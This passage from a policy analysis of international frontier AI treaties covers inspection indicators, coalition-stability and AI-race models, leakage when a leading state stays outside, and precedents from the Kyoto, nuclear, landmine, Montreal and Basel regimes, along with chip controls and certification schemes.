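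Belfield answers the first objection by arguing that testing models will provide the missing evidence about how dangerous they are. A cap on computation also avoids part of the problem, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run without agreeing on whether the model is safe. Counting chips requires different skills from evaluating models, so the shortage of evaluators need not prevent an agency from starting. Belfield answers the claim that AI is intangible software by arguing that training it still takes expensive machines and a lot of electricity. This is a good reply for training, but it doesn't address copied model weights.

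How quickly an agency can act depends partly on its design. The emergency powers in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let officials change a threshold in a day, although a veto could reverse the change a month later. Scher and colleagues also show that governments can inspect private companies closely when they want to. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

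Both sides regard the IAEA as largely successful, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By their standard, an AI agency that matched the IAEA's record would have failed. A similar record would still be worth having for a government with a more modest aim, such as delaying the most dangerous models or reassuring a rival.

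Defenders of the IAEA model don't propose copying it exactly. Belfield would build on the safety institutes, and Scher and colleagues borrow from arms control treaties as well as the IAEA. American reluctance is the objection they have not overcome. Belfield's plan requires the United States to lead, and the other two plans require it to accept checks alongside China.

### Signs that inspections are failing

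Governments would learn more from the agency's chip accounts than from a report that inspectors found no violations, which is weak evidence because inspectors may have looked in the wrong places. The number of chips that manufacturers have made should roughly equal the number on the register, plus those in small private clusters and those destroyed under supervision. If the unexplained gap grows from one update to the next, someone is probably building up an undeclared stock.

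Inspectors' access is another indicator. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. If visits regularly take weeks to arrange, an operator has time to change what the chips are doing. Governments should also worry if a rising share of computing power is in facilities that qualify for lighter checks, or if inspectors visit only sites that volunteer.

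The rules could also fall behind the technology. If a cap stays the same for two years while algorithms improve threefold each year, a training run within the cap could match one that used nine times as much computation when the cap began. Repeated vetoes of emergency changes would show that the leading states no longer wanted the cap to work.

The clearest warning might be a company releasing a model that is far better than its declared training runs can explain. The company may have found a more efficient method or used computing power it did not declare. Inspectors should be able to find out which by repeating part of the training. If the company's government refuses to let them, the other parties should assume they can no longer rely on its declarations.

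## How a leading developer outside a treaty changes what it achieves

A frontier AI treaty can reduce risk even if a leading developer stays outside, because the parties' own companies become safer. But the outsider may speed up in response, and the parties may leave if they think they are falling behind. These reactions could cancel the treaty's whole benefit. Climate, nuclear and landmine treaties have all had powerful outsiders, with very different results.

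### Four effects

Most obviously, the treaty does not cover the outsider's activity. If the United States did not join a cap on training runs, the cap would not apply in the country with about 72% of the world's AI computing power. This gap would exist even if American companies did not change their behavior in response to the treaty.

Leakage occurs when they do react. An American laboratory might hire London researchers whose project the treaty had stopped, or a British company might move its largest training runs to Texas. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the superintelligence draft, warns that even a few such researchers could greatly help a programme outside the treaty, because not many people can advance frontier AI.

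The parties also lose some of their position relative to the outsider, because they give up capabilities, sales or military advantages that it keeps. They bear this loss even if no accident happens.

Finally, other states become less willing to join or stay. Companies that expect cheaper competition from outside the treaty will lobby their governments against joining. The MIRI team adds that members have to monitor the non-parties, and that this burden is heaviest at the start, when few members share it. Small countries are the most likely to hesitate.

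A government should estimate these effects separately, because a large uncovered share does not imply much leakage. If American companies are already working as fast as their chips allow, a treaty among other countries may cause little extra activity in the United States.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the world has five frontier developers, and each has a 2% chance of a severe accident in any year. If accidents at different developers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

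A treaty that binds all five developers and lowers each one's chance to 0.5% reduces the total to 2.5%. If three of the five stay outside and do not change their behaviour, the total is 1 − 0.995² × 0.98³, or 6.8%. The treaty then achieves about two fifths of the reduction it would achieve with all five inside, as one would expect when it binds two of the five.

Now suppose the three outsiders see a chance to pull ahead, so they cut their safety testing and reach 3% each. The total returns to 9.6%, which erases the treaty's gain even though both parties have kept all their promises.

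The table shows results for different numbers of outsiders. The last column gives the yearly risk each outsider would have to reach for the total to return to 9.6%.

| Developers outside | Total if they stay at 2% | Total if they race and reach 3% | Risk per outsider that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
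| 4 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 2.4% |

A single outsider would have to become almost four times as dangerous to cancel the gain, while four outsiders would need to become only a fifth more dangerous. In the table, if one of the two remaining parties left and joined the race, the total would rise from 9.6% to 11.9%, which is worse than having no treaty.

Leakage could increase the risk without any racing. If the treaty led investors to set up a sixth developer outside it, also with a 2% risk, the total risk with three of the original developers outside would rise from 6.8% to 8.7%.

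The independence assumption is probably wrong, because developers use similar methods and could share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, an accident at a safer developer would happen only when the same flaw also caused one at every riskier developer. The total risk would then equal that of the riskiest developer, which is 2% both without a treaty and with a single outsider, so the treaty would not reduce the total risk until every developer had joined.

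### Why large coalitions fall apart

The example assumes fixed membership, but states choose whether to join. Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* which agreements can survive when no authority can force a state to join or stay. The standard version of the result requires only simple algebra.

Suppose n identical states can each make an effort q to reduce a shared risk, and Q is their total effort. Each state's payoff is

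bQ − cq²/2

where b is what a state gains from one unit of anyone's effort, and c sets how fast the cost of effort rises. A state acting alone counts only its own gain. One more unit of effort brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k states count the gains to all k members, so each of them stops at q = kb/c.

Now let one member leave, and let the other k − 1 adjust their effort to the coalition's smaller size. If effort is measured in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c:

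- The state that leaves cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2 in costs.
- It loses k − 1 in benefits from its own reduced effort.
- It loses another k − 1 because each of the remaining k − 1 members reduces its effort by 1.

Staying is worthwhile only if the saving is no greater than the loss:

(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1)

This simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only when k is from 1 to 3. A stable coalition can therefore have at most three states, and with exactly three, each is indifferent between staying and leaving.

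With ten states and b = c = 1, each state gets 9.5 if none cooperate and 50 if all do. But a state that leaves the coalition of ten gets 81.5, because it still benefits from the efforts of the other nine. In a stable coalition of three, the members get 11.5 each and the seven outsiders get 15.5 each.

In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same limit in different notation and notes that it doesn't depend on b or c. A more serious danger makes cooperation more valuable, but members also do more in response, so they would save more by leaving. In this model, convincing governments that AI is more dangerous would lead a coalition's members to do more but wouldn't make the coalition larger.

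Real treaties often have far more than three members, which economists call the paradox of international agreements. One explanation is that many treaties require little of their members. Another is that the model makes leaving too easy. In agreements Harstad describes, the remaining members respond to a departure by signing only a short-term deal. Everyone invests less under that deal, which also hurts the state that left. States may also stay because they expect that others would leave if they did. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) finds that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

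### What changes with two unequal leaders

Caps on the largest training runs depend mainly on two states, the United States and China, and that number is within Barrett's limit. If b = c = 1, each gets 2 from cooperating and 1.5 from not cooperating, so neither gains by leaving openly. The number of states needed is therefore not the main obstacle.

Secret cheating is more tempting. A state that reduces its effort from 2 to 1 while the other keeps its promise gets a payoff of 2.5. This temptation is why a limit between two rivals depends so heavily on verification. Like Hirshleifer's rules, the formula leaves out rivalry. If a state also gained from being ahead, it would be more tempted to cheat.

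Inequality between states also makes a treaty's effect depend on which states join. A coalition missing one of ten identical states would lack a tenth of the possible effort, but a coalition of every state except the United States would lack control over most of the world's AI computing power. A treaty with 60 parties could therefore achieve less than an agreement between two.

Inequality alone does not make cooperation easier. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how badly pollution harms them, and found that stable coalitions, where they existed, were still very small. Other work that Harstad reviews suggests that very unequal countries may need payments between them before a large coalition can form. For AI, a state that believes it is winning may need something in return for slowing down.

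### Models of an AI race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine the rivalry that Barrett's formula omits. They model two companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

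Before any disaster, a company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which summarizes how dangerous a race would be:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a slowdown, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a joint slowdown can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
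- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown can last, but a race in which both always go at full speed cannot.

The middle case, where the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, is the most instructive for a treaty with a determined outsider. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396. Racing at once is better, but only by about 1.5%, with a payoff of 0.3448. By their formula, two companies that started level and slowed down together would get 0.4 each.

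A leading state could sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because the longer companies can hide a new model before releasing it, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, the slowdown lasts only if that period is short enough.

The model assumes that both sides know how large the hazard is and would lose equally from a disaster. Governments disagree about the hazard, and one that believes it is low will think it is in the first case, where racing is always the better choice. Evidence of danger might therefore do more to persuade an outsider to join an AI treaty than it does in Barrett's model.

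Some researchers think racing is a mistake even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses illustrative payoffs in which two states get 5 each if both hold back, but if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race, but a state that holds back alone gets the worst result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

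These conclusions depend on how much the winner gains. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) finds that in a winner-takes-all race, there is always a range of prizes for which racing is self-destructive, unless safety research is complete or an accident would do no damage. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement's stability depends largely on how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning. An outsider can gain that advantage without violating the agreement.

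### Kyoto without the United States

The best measurement of leakage comes from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which, according to Harstad, set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of 37 countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and developing countries such as China ratified it without having to accept limits.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding commitments added around 8% to the emissions caused by producing the goods that committed countries imported from uncommitted ones. Emissions per unit of those imports rose by about 3%, so the committed countries were also buying dirtier goods.

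Countries that chose to accept limits may have differed from the rest in other ways. The research therefore used a country's ratification of the International Criminal Court to help predict its Kyoto commitment, because joining the court suggests a willingness to join treaties but should not affect the carbon in traded goods. In a related comparison of 1995–2000 with 2004–2007, Felbermayr (2018) found that Kyoto reduced emissions within the committed countries but did not affect their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes.

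This is good evidence that leakage happened. The 8% figure describes imports, not the share of Kyoto's benefit that was lost, and the footprint result suggests that the loss may have been much larger than 8%. The research also doesn't isolate the effect of the American absence, because the uncommitted countries included China, whose exports were booming after it joined the WTO in 2001.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and its environment minister argued that the protocol could not work without the United States and China. However, Canada was far above its emissions limit and would have had to pay for other countries' reductions to comply, so the minister's argument may have been as much an excuse as a reason for leaving.

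An AI restriction could leak faster than Kyoto did, because a company can rent computing power abroad within days if the machines are available, while moving a steel industry takes years. But the machines are scarce, and governments already restrict their export, which they did not do with steelmaking equipment, so Kyoto's 8% does not predict how much an AI restriction would leak.

### Outsiders to the nuclear treaty

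The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, is a more encouraging precedent. China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty has still survived, and most states that could have built a bomb have not done so.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, but countries outside it did some harm. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked on Pakistan's bomb, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which were all parties at the time. An outsider can therefore weaken a treaty by supplying parties that want to cheat. In AI, a non-party could do this by renting out unmonitored computing power. Pakistan also said for years that it would join only if India did, so India's absence helped keep Pakistan out.

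The MIRI team considers North Korea and Iran good examples of how to deal with states that defy such a treaty. North Korea faced severe sanctions, and other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But North Korea still has its weapons, so its case is better evidence that other states can punish defiance than that they can stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, so its legal position remains disputed.

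A more basic limit of the comparison is that the two leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, were members from the beginning and pressed others to join. The treaty therefore shows that a regime can survive with some countries outside it when the leaders support it, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI treaty could survive without the leading developer.

### Landmines and Russia's neighbours

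The landmine treaty was a test of that harder case. In Ottawa in December 1997, 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters hoped the ban would stigmatize the weapon and so restrain countries outside it too.

American policy gives this hope mixed support. In 2014 Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may have influenced the two periods of restraint, but it did not prevent either reversal. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

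In 2025, five members bordering Russia decided to leave the treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, explained his country's decision by citing its long border with Russia, which was not a party to the treaty.

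That is unusually direct evidence of an outsider driving parties away. However, Russia had been outside the treaty from the start, and Finland and Poland knew this when they joined in 2012. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to reconsider. Norway also borders Russia and has not left. Parties can apparently tolerate an outsider for years, until it becomes a threat they feel they can't counter within the treaty's rules.

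UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Finland's withdrawal took only six months and that Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on mines. By October, Finland was moving to restart domestic landmine production (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Ukraine, which is at war, says it has suspended the treaty, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow this.

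An AI treaty could face the same kind of crisis sooner. A party that saw an outsider's AI agents hacking into its hospitals might decide it needed equally capable models for its own defence.

### Whether an outsider must be the leader

Russia's mines are no better than Finland's, so an outsider doesn't need superior technology to make parties leave a treaty. In AI, the effect of a leading developer staying outside depends partly on how far behind the others are. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Ahmed (2026) collected the newest estimates in late November for *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and they mostly point to a similar gap. Bloomberg Intelligence is more impressed by China's progress, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after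 DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026).

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, Mozilla's estimate of September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Ahmed |
| China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months, perhaps widening to 9 | Ahmed |
| Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
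| Best Chinese and American scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3%, down from 15% earlier in 2026 | The Business Times |

The last row is consistent with the others. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but a small difference can represent months of work, especially on a test where the leading models all do well. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

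If an outsider trails the treaty's parties by L months and keeps its present pace while they slow to a fraction s of theirs, it catches up after L/(1 − s) months. An outsider seven months behind would catch up in seven months if the parties stopped completely, and in 14 if they continued at half speed. If the United States alone stopped completely, it would lose its lead in less than a year, based on the gaps of three to nine months in Ahmed's article.

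The real delay could be longer, because followers benefit from the leaders' work and might progress more slowly without it. Some train their models on the answers of better ones (distillation), which would help them less if the leaders stopped releasing improved models. Followers also have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

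It could also be shorter if the outsider suddenly gained access to chips. Finke worries about a state that starts well behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so the parties might have little time to respond. Finke thinks this sudden access to chips might even qualify as a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention lets states invoke, under strict conditions, as grounds for leaving a treaty.

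An outsider therefore matters only if it leads or is close enough to catch up while the treaty is in force. China is clearly close enough, but a country with few chips and no frontier company is not, unless companies or researchers move there.

Fear that China is catching up may matter more than how many months ahead the United States is. Dario Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If any Chinese success counts as evidence of catching up, no lead will ever feel safe, and the United States could treat China as a reason to stay out of a treaty even when China is far behind.

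### The case for going ahead without a leading state

If a treaty cannot start until every leading state joins, any one of them can block it. Supporters of starting without a leader can also point to the invented example, in which two safer developers reduced total risk from 9.6% to 6.8% as long as the others did not race. They can add that members may join later, as China and France joined the nuclear treaty after 22 years.

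States without frontier developers also have some influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that they cannot regulate the creation of a model but can influence how companies deploy it and what its developers must demonstrate. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Forethought, a research organization, suggests that such countries could demand access to American frontier AI by threatening to supply China instead, though it acknowledges that this is far outside what their governments would now consider.

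The MIRI team goes further and argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". A coalition that controlled chips and chip factories could slow dangerous projects elsewhere, because outsiders' chips would wear out or become obsolete. But the team's coalition would include the United States and China. This is a good argument for starting before the last few countries join, but a much weaker one for starting without a country that leads in AI. Without the United States, the coalition would have to withhold chips from the country that designs most of them and on which Taiwan depends for its security.

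The strongest objection to going ahead without the United States is that the treaty would restrain the wrong developers. States that host no frontier company would give up almost nothing by accepting a cap on training runs, so their restraint would probably change little. A cap would restrict China much more, but China has no reason to slow down alone while its main rival pulls further ahead.

This objection is much weaker for duties that don't require restraint. If Japan and Britain agree to report AI accidents to each other, American absence makes their reports less complete but doesn't make either country regret sending them.

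## Treaty terms that draw in or contain a non-party state

When a leading state stays outside a frontier AI treaty, the drafters can delay the treaty until it joins, restrict trade with it, withhold chips from it, or let it commit in stages. Each approach has precedents, but trade bans and export controls have worked best when the United States helped impose them. Chips give other states the most power over China, although the United States already restricts their sale there. No group of states has comparable power over the United States, so if it stays out, terms that make joining easy will probably work better than penalties.

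### When the treaty takes effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers insisted on a list that included India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India had already said it would not sign, and saw the list as an attempt to coerce it.

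Nearly 180 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The list protects parties from being bound while a listed state stays outside, but it also gives each listed state a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

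Signatories to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built its monitoring network even though the treaty hasn't taken effect. The network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Governments could do something similar for AI by starting a chip register and a network of incident contacts before enough states have ratified a cap on training runs.

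The landmine treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took effect 15 months after it opened for signature, without the United States, Russia or China. A ratification threshold this low would suit an AI treaty on incident reporting better than one that caps training runs.

Drafters can also make a treaty's entry into force depend on the parties' share of the regulated activity instead of naming states. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialized countries that accounted for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

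An AI treaty could base its entry-into-force threshold on shares of computing power. Epoch AI's October estimate puts the United States at 72% and China at about 10%, so any threshold above 28% would require the United States, and one above 90% would require both. But the two countries together have only 82%, so a treaty with a threshold above 90% would also have to wait for states with nearly half of the rest. If drafters need both countries, it is simpler to name them in the treaty.

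The best solution is probably to set a separate condition for each part of the treaty to take effect. Incident reporting and shared tests could start after ten ratifications, and the cap only after both the United States and China had ratified.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contains the best-known trade measures against non-parties. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them by 1993. Parties also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. These bans did not apply to a non-party that followed the protocol's limits and supplied data to show this.

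Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because Article 4 restricts trade with non-parties. A country that imported its refrigerants would have lost its supply by staying outside, and an exporter of refrigerators would have lost customers. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products from non-parties began.

China and India had large home markets and less to fear from the bans. They joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and manufacturers were finding substitutes. All this happened within a few years, so it is hard to say how many countries would have joined without the Article 4 bans. The bans probably made it expensive to stay outside the treaty, and the funding and substitutes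 helped countries afford to join.

The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, ratified the treaty in 1988. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade bans can bring in smaller producers and importers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work against a leading producer.

### Why a trade ban needs many members

Barrett's coalition model, in which at most three identical states cooperate, shows what a trade ban can add. Suppose there are ten states, trade with each other state is worth 5 to a state, and treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. A state that leaves a coalition of k members loses its trade with k − 1 states but regains trade with the 10 − k outsiders. Its net trade loss is

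5(k − 1) − 5(10 − k) = 5(2k − 11)

Without the ban, the state would gain (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving, so it stays only if its trade loss is at least that large.

| Members | Gain from leaving without a trade ban | Trade lost by leaving | Does each member stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −5 | No |
| 6 | 7.5 | 5 | No |
| 7 | 12 | 15 | Yes |
| 8 | 17.5 | 25 | Yes |
| 10 | 31.5 | 45 | Yes |

If only five of the ten states join the treaty, a ban on trade with non-members backfires, because each member has more trading partners outside the treaty than inside. With seven members, no member wants to leave, and the remaining three states gain by joining. Drafters should therefore delay the ban until enough states have ratified.

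The states in this example are identical, but real markets differ in size. For most countries, losing trade with the United States would be far worse than losing trade with several smaller partners. A trade ban against the United States might therefore need more members than it could attract.

### The Basel Convention's exception

The 1989 Basel Convention forbids its parties from trading hazardous waste with non-parties, but Article 11 lets them make separate agreements with a non-party if the waste receives equally sound treatment. The United States, which signed the convention in 1990 but has not ratified it, trades waste through an OECD arrangement and agreements with countries such as Canada and Mexico.

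Article 11 made it much easier for the United States to stay outside the convention, but Canada and Mexico might not have accepted a convention that ended their waste trade with their largest neighbour. The exception probably kept some parties in while reducing the pressure on a leading non-party to join.

An AI treaty could include a similar exception. Japan, for instance, could keep buying American models if an agreement with the United States required the same tests as the treaty. Because Japan would want the models, it might accept weaker tests as equivalent. The treaty's parties could reduce this risk by reviewing each agreement and giving it an expiry date.

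### Whether an AI version would survive trade law

No country has challenged Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol at the WTO, so no ruling settles whether treaty members may ban trade with a WTO member that has not joined their treaty. The closest guidance comes from a dispute over a US ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 they accepted a revised ban that allowed comparable programmes.

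An AI trade ban would have a better chance under WTO rules if it depended on how a country regulates its developers rather than on whether that country has ratified the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that follow its limits is a good model. WTO members could also waive the relevant rules, as they did in 2003 for trade restrictions on conflict diamonds. But they usually grant waivers by consensus, which the United States or China could block.

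A well-designed ban could probably survive a legal challenge, especially if it is justified on health or security grounds. But a government that lost the case could still retaliate outside the WTO, which is a bigger concern than the ruling.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes restricting chip sales to put pressure on states outside the treaty. His Secure Chips Agreement borrows from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of his proposed International AI Agency.

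The plan would begin with a chip register and random audits, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any chip that disappeared. Later chips would have security features, such as a limit on the speed of connections between them, which would make them less useful for training a large model. Parties would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last phase.

The restriction would be narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. It could still have a strong effect, because newer chips would soon outperform any that companies had stockpiled. It would also discourage "compute havens", countries that attract developers by leaving them unregulated.

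Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, but in 2024 he considered the amount relatively small. That view is harder to defend now that Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. Belfield also expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a rule that divides states into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. In a UN committee, China has already criticized existing export control groups, with support from several developing countries, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control.

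*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes beyond trade by requiring parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop dangerous development anywhere. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, only forbids its parties to help others get nuclear weapons. The broader duty would make sense if one violation could be catastrophic, but a non-party might see it as permission for sabotage or an attack. That would be especially dangerous if the non-party had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

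### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining controls on chips with controls on AI products. Its jurisdictional certification plan would create an International AI Organization to judge how well governments regulate civilian developers.

If Brazil wanted certification, it might have to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, two example thresholds from Trager and colleagues. The organization would examine Brazil's law and how well its regulators enforced it. Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. Once certified, Brazil could trade without these restrictions.

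Civil aviation works in a similar way. In 2021 the US aviation authority downgraded Mexico's safety rating for failing to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the United States restored the rating in 2023.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, checks both a country's rules and whether they work in practice. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey or black list, which can make banks reluctant to deal with them. Pakistan passed a series of laws while on the grey list and left it in 2022. However, Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years, so the pressure works less well on governments that already accept isolation. Much of the pressure depends on access to American banks and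 the dollar.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions themselves a condition of certification. Normally, states have to agree to punish a violation, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, they would impose the penalty automatically unless they agreed not to. But if a large market left, other states might follow, and the certification system could collapse.

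Import bans would also be hard to enforce. In 1993 the Montreal Protocol's parties decided it was not feasible to ban imports of goods made with, but not containing, ozone-damaging chemicals. AI poses the same problem. Customs officers could identify a robot that contains a banned model, but a car designed with the model's help would look like any other car. Banning AI models and services would be more practical than banning everything made with their help.

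Another difficulty is that national laws take different forms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru use only absolute bans, while other countries allow some activities under conditions. The certifying organization would therefore have to judge what each law achieves, much as the Financial Action Task Force does. Ho and colleagues also suggest helping states meet the standards, so that poor countries don't lose access to AI only because they lack regulators.

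A leading state outside the treaty could benefit from certification because it need not depend on ratification. If the treaty allowed it, the United States could earn certification through its own laws, without a two-thirds Senate vote for the treaty. China could also earn it through its own laws. Both countries would still have to let foreign auditors judge their regulators.

### Which supplier states would have to join

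Chip controls put pressure on states that import chips or chipmaking machines. They are much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and supply software and parts that other producers need.

| Input | Main suppliers | Could they withhold it from the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs and design software | United States | No, American companies already have it |
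| Machines that print advanced chips | Netherlands, with German optics | In principle, but the machines contain American parts |
| Other chip-making equipment and materials | United States and Japan | Only in part |
| Manufacturing of advanced chips | Taiwan and South Korea | In principle, but both depend on American military protection |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea and United States | Only in part |
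| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | Yes, but only if China joined the effort |

If China stayed outside, the agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the five suppliers that Belfield lists. Germany should also join because it supplies optics for chipmaking, and so should countries through which smugglers could resell chips, such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Countries that rent out computing power would also have to restrict remote access.

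Several of these suppliers already cooperate. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict sales of advanced chip-making machines to China, according to International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales*. China therefore already faces most of the penalty that the proposed agreement would threaten. That agreement could add a promise to relax the controls if China accepted the safeguards. The United States would have to support that promise, but it tightened its chip restrictions in November.

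If the United States stayed outside the treaty, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would all have to join and withhold supplies from the country. If Taiwan refused to make Nvidia's chips, American AI companies would soon run short of them, but Taiwan would lose its largest AI customers and risk its American military protection. The United States could also retaliate against the treaty's members with rules like those it introduced in 2022, which stop foreign companies that use American inputs from selling certain chips to China.

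Forethought recommends that these suppliers use their leverage while helping the United States, which is more realistic than a chip embargo. In return for their cooperation, they could ask for early access to test results or a say in safety standards.

Taiwan also creates a legal problem because most states do not recognize it as a state, and China would probably oppose its membership in a treaty. The drafters could let it join as a separate customs territory, as the WTO did. Otherwise, Taiwan could follow the rules under its own law, as it did when it phased out the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, which it could not join.

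### A framework with later protocols

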